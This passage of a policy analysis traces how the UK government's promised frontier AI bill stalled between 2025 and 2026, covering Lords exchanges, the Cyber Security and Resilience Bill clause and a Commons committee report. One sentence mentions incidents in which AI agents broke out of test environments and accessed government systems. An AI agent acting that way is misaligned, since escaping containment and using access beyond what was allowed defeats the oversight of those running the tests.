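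On 21 July, Clement-Jones quoted a government warning from February, in which Kyle had said that state-sponsored hackers were using AI to write malicious code and that criminals were using deepfakes for fraud. Kyle had called these "real, tangible harms, happening right now". Clement-Jones asked why, in that case, ministers were not acting more urgently.

Vallance only partly answered this. He agreed that the issue was urgent and cited the laws on online safety, data and crime as evidence that the government was acting, but Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, under the Conservatives. More importantly, he had told Lord Patel in February that control of frontier models was the area other laws left unregulated. Those laws may help against a fraudster with a deepfake, but they do much less about a powerful model that helps hackers write malicious code.

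In the same session, Viscount Stansgate asked whether the bill would have pre-legislative scrutiny, in which a parliamentary committee examines a draft before the government formally introduces it. This usually improves a bill but takes months, so peers would also have learned something about the timetable if Vallance had said yes. According to Hansard, he said the consultation would need "very widespread engagement right across Parliament". He did not say whether the government would publish a draft bill.

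Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, took the delay for granted. She asked mainly about public datasets and the government's plans for sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that Britain controls itself, but she began the last part of her question by noting that ministers had "pushed back the timeline of the promised AI Bill". Vallance replied about the £500 million for sovereign AI and a project to make creative work easier to license. She had not asked him to explain the delay, and he did not dispute it. This was the closest he came in the Lords to confirming what Kyle had said in June.

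### "I cannot confirm beyond that"

Holmes asked during a session on another subject on 3 September when the consultation paper would appear, and suggested September. According to Hansard, Vallance replied that it would not be September and that he could not confirm anything further. He also said "there is a consultation on the AI Bill", presumably meaning one the government was preparing, since it had not published any.

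Two months earlier he had written that the government would launch the consultation by the end of the year. He did not withdraw that promise in September, and the government still had until the end of December to keep it. But he declined to repeat the date when Holmes gave him an easy chance to do so.

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary that month. City AM noted in *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* that ministers had still not published even a consultation. By 17 November the government was telling the Lords that it could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025).

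A partial search of the parliamentary record from then until Vallance left office in July 2026 found no further answer from him about the bill. He may have given one on 16 July 2026, when the Lords heard a question on AI legislation, but Westminster Brief's transcript does not name the minister who opened the reply. He attended the hearing on 3 March 2026 recorded in the Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, by then a committee member, asked whether the government still intended to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing, as she had promised from the front bench in July 2024. Kendall and the department's top official answered her, and Vallance did not join in.

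## What the government did after his last answer

By autumn 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister at DSIT and the business department, was answering for the government on AI. On 17 November Lord Holmes asked her when ministers would publish the consultation and introduce a bill. According to Hansard, she said the government did not "speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions" and that she could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill". She promised to keep Parliament updated on "the timings of any consultations".

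Governments rarely reveal the contents of the next King's Speech, so she had a fair reason not to give a date for the bill. That reason did not apply to the consultation, which a department can publish whenever it likes. Vallance had promised a consultation in 2025, and she did not repeat that promise, although six weeks of the year remained.

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, now on the back benches, asked whether lessons from testing AI threats would inform any future legislation. Baroness Lloyd said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and that its research would "continue to inform our approach". She did not mention legislation or the statutory footing that Baroness Jones had promised the institute the year before.

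### The consultation that did not come

The year ended without a consultation, so the government missed the one firm deadline Vallance had given.

On 8 January 2026, peers debated how to keep advanced AI controllable, at the request of the Conservative Lord Fairfax of Cameron (Parallel Parliament, 2026). One peer asked for the government's timescale, but the minister gave none. Westminster Brief's transcript does not name the minister, but peers called him "he", which rules out Baroness Lloyd. Another peer asked whether regulating AI at the point of use let the developers of general models avoid regulation. The minister replied that AI had several levels, including infrastructure, data and models, and asked, "At which level are we going to regulate?"

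Labour had answered that question in its manifesto, and Vallance had answered it again in April 2025, when he said new legislation would cover the newest general models. The minister added that he personally thought it would be "very difficult for us to have one AI regulation Bill to cover everything". That is a good argument against the cross-sector law Lord Holmes wanted, but it doesn't apply to the bill Labour had promised, which was never meant to cover everything.

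On 26 January Lord Clement-Jones quoted the manifesto pledge and said that, 18 months on, peers had seen "neither the promised consultation nor any draft legislation". Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) names Baroness Lloyd as the minister who replied. She did not dispute this, but said existing regulators were already acting, citing data protection guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office and a trial scheme for AI medical devices. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, she then promised to keep peers updated "should and when we bring forward a consultation ahead of any potential legislation".

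In July 2025 Vallance said the government was preparing a consultation. Six months later, the government no longer said there would be one. "Should and when" may have been a slip in an unscripted answer, but her prepared reply in November had already referred to "any consultations".

The following week, on 3 February, a minister used a new stock phrase in the Lords, "We will legislate where necessary", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Like "in due course", this is a promise ministers can't break, because they decide what is necessary. Labour had already decided in 2024 that a law on the most powerful models was necessary.

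Peers raised the issue again on 4 June, in a debate Lord Holmes had secured on the case for a cross-sector AI bill. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, asked Baroness Lloyd when the government would launch its consultation. In her reply, which Westminster Brief transcribes, Baroness Lloyd discussed regulators, defence, skills and the AI Security Institute, but did not mention it. Searches up to early December 2026 found no sign that the government had published the consultation.

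### A King's Speech with no AI bill

The session that opened in July 2024 lasted until the spring of 2026, much longer than the usual year, but the government still did not introduce an AI bill. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI regulation bill, as Lord Taylor pointed out in the June debate. Lord Clement-Jones called the pledge "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation".

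Baroness Lloyd pointed instead to the regulating for growth bill, which ministers had announced in the speech. It would allow sandboxes across the whole economy, like the one Vallance had recommended for AI in 2023, and businesses could then sell successful products more widely. She said much existing law assumed that vehicles had people in them and ships had crews. A company testing a crewless ship might therefore break the law, however safe the ship was, and a sandbox would let the company test it legally.

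Lord Clement-Jones said the government's briefing notes allowed for ministers to disapply the relevant law permanently after a successful trial, and he feared a "Henry VIII power grab". A Henry VIII power lets ministers change an Act of Parliament without a new Act.

The regulating for growth bill is not the promised AI bill, because it would relax existing duties for many kinds of business, whereas the manifesto promised new duties for a few developers. In March, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had asked Baroness Lloyd about legislation on superintelligent AI during a session on the AI growth lab, another plan for trials of this kind. She made a similar distinction, telling him that the proposals for the lab were "separate", as Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026) records.

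In the June debate, a Conservative peer asked why the government had changed its approach. The peer described the original commitment as a cross-sector law, which it never was, but Baroness Lloyd did not correct this. She answered that AI was a general-purpose technology and that regulators understood their own sectors. Vallance had made the same argument in 2024 and 2025 while promising a bill for the most powerful models. If the argument was compatible with the bill then, it does not explain why the government later dropped the bill.

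Lord Holmes then asked what happened in a field with no competent regulator, a question he had put to Vallance the previous July. Baroness Lloyd said that the regulator "for whichever market we are talking about" was well placed to judge.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, raised the other half of the 2024 plan, which was to give the AI Security Institute a statutory footing. He warned that a future government could repurpose or close the institute overnight, and said he had proposed a private member's bill to do this but had not won a place in the ballot. Baroness Lloyd praised the institute and promised it funding, which a later government could withdraw.

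On 16 July a minister again cited the regulating for growth bill when peers asked about AI legislation. The minister was not Vallance, since peers referred to her as "she". One peer said the AI Security Institute could not compel companies to engage with it, and asked when AI regulation would come. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that "we will legislate where we need to". She later said the government would always look for gaps in the law, but did not say whether the institute's lack of powers was one.

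### A new government and a new minister

Vallance resigned on 20 July 2026, citing personal reasons. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, abolished DSIT the same day. No evidence links the resignation to the AI bill.

In September the Guardian reported that work on a law for testing frontier models had lapsed late in Starmer's government. If so, officials were still working on a narrow bill at some point after ministers stopped promising one in the Lords. The government would also have let the work lapse without telling Parliament, since the statement "we will legislate where we need to" would have been equally true before and after the lapse.

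Burnham gave responsibility for AI to Kanishka Narayan, who sat in the Cabinet Office and attended cabinet. In September Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". His reply neither revived nor withdrew the 2024 pledge. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) on 8 October described the government as struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

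Four days later, in a speech at Imperial College London titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone". He compared the present to the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, he said, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate of four to enforce them.

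The comparison with factory inspectors supports the bill more than it supports waiting. The inspectors were short of staff but had laws to enforce, which the AI Security Institute lacks. In a written statement the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists and that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks. But the institute still relied on those companies to let it test their models.

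The measures he announced were mostly about defence. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government would extend two pilots in which AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its computer systems. Officials would prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision, and study how to report near misses. Narayan told developers they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, though no British law required them to hold it back.

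### The clause in the cyber bill

The Cabinet Office also said the government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from disruption. Ministers announced the bill in 2024, in the same programme that left out an AI bill. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the government carried it over into the new session, and it had reached the Lords by June 2026.

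On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment to it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation (rules made under powers in an Act) and would consult industry.

Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article in UnHerd, that the new clause would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models. Companies that refused could face sanctions. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith objected that the government had tabled all this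 at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps a single day to examine it.

The bill then returned to the Commons, where MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It was still going through Parliament at the end of that month.

As these accounts describe it, the clause would meet part of the 2024 pledge. It would be binding, unlike the institute's agreements with developers, and it could apply to the American companies that make most of the leading models sold in Britain. A power to order tests also goes further than Vallance's position in November 2024, when he called voluntary testing the correct model.

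But Labour promised to regulate developers because their models were the most powerful, while the clause seems to apply to them according to whether an essential service depends on their model. The clause might therefore not cover a company that trained a model far more capable than any before it but used it only in its own laboratory, or sold it only to the public. Labour's pledge would have covered that company. The clause might also cover the maker of a much weaker model that a power company had built into its control room.

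The clause is also part of a law about keeping essential services running, so it is poorly suited to other dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. It would give ministers powers they might never use, whereas the pledge was for "binding regulation", which developers would have to follow whether or not ministers issued an order. Neither account mentions putting the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing.

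Baroness Jones had promised that the government would consult before legislating, but with this clause it asked Parliament for the powers first and planned to consult industry afterwards.

### "Guardrails for growth"

On 18 November, a month after the government tabled the clause, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which states that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour MPs.

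They found ten gaps. For instance, the government had no statutory power to access models and no power to restrict or halt a release. Companies did not have to report incidents, or show evidence that a model was safe before releasing it. People harmed by AI had too little redress, and whistleblowers too little protection. The committee called for international agreements, new digital rights and new legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

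The clause might help with access to models and with independent checks on companies' safety claims, at least where the developer supplied an essential service. The work on near misses might eventually lead to compulsory reporting. But Smith does not list a power to stop a release.

The committee based its case on the limits of voluntary cooperation. It valued the AI Security Institute's work but noted that the institute was not a regulator. A company can refuse the institute access to a model before release, or release one that the institute considers unsafe. This had been true since 2023, and in December 2024 Kyle had told MPs that it was time to put the voluntary code into law. After incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, the committee asked for much more than Kyle had planned.

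### Reynolds's case against a national law

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a new AI law on the BBC on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). His main worry was that Britain might legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Officials similarly feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

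The worry is reasonable, because Britain has no general-purpose model that rivals the leading ones, and a company that disliked British rules could release its models elsewhere first. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, compared with the US. The figure was 11% in the EU, which has a broad AI law.

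Those numbers are not conclusive, but they make the danger look smaller than Reynolds suggested. The EU still got most models on time despite having an AI law, and Britain already had delays without one. A strict British testing duty might put companies off more than the EU's rules have, especially since Britain is a smaller market. Byrne answered that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

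Vallance had also warned MPs against one country acting alone, but he said at the same hearing that the government was committed to a bill. Reynolds used a similar argument to reject the idea of a bill. The leading developers were already mostly foreign when Labour made its promise in 2024, so Reynolds's objection applied equally then.

Reynolds's claim to the BBC that no single country could pass a law on frontier AI is also hard to reconcile with the cyber bill. Seven weeks before the interview, his own government had asked Parliament for the power to make foreign developers test their models. He could reply that companies will more readily tolerate a power ministers rarely use than a duty that applies to every release. But he would then be arguing about how Britain should write such a law, not whether it could pass one.
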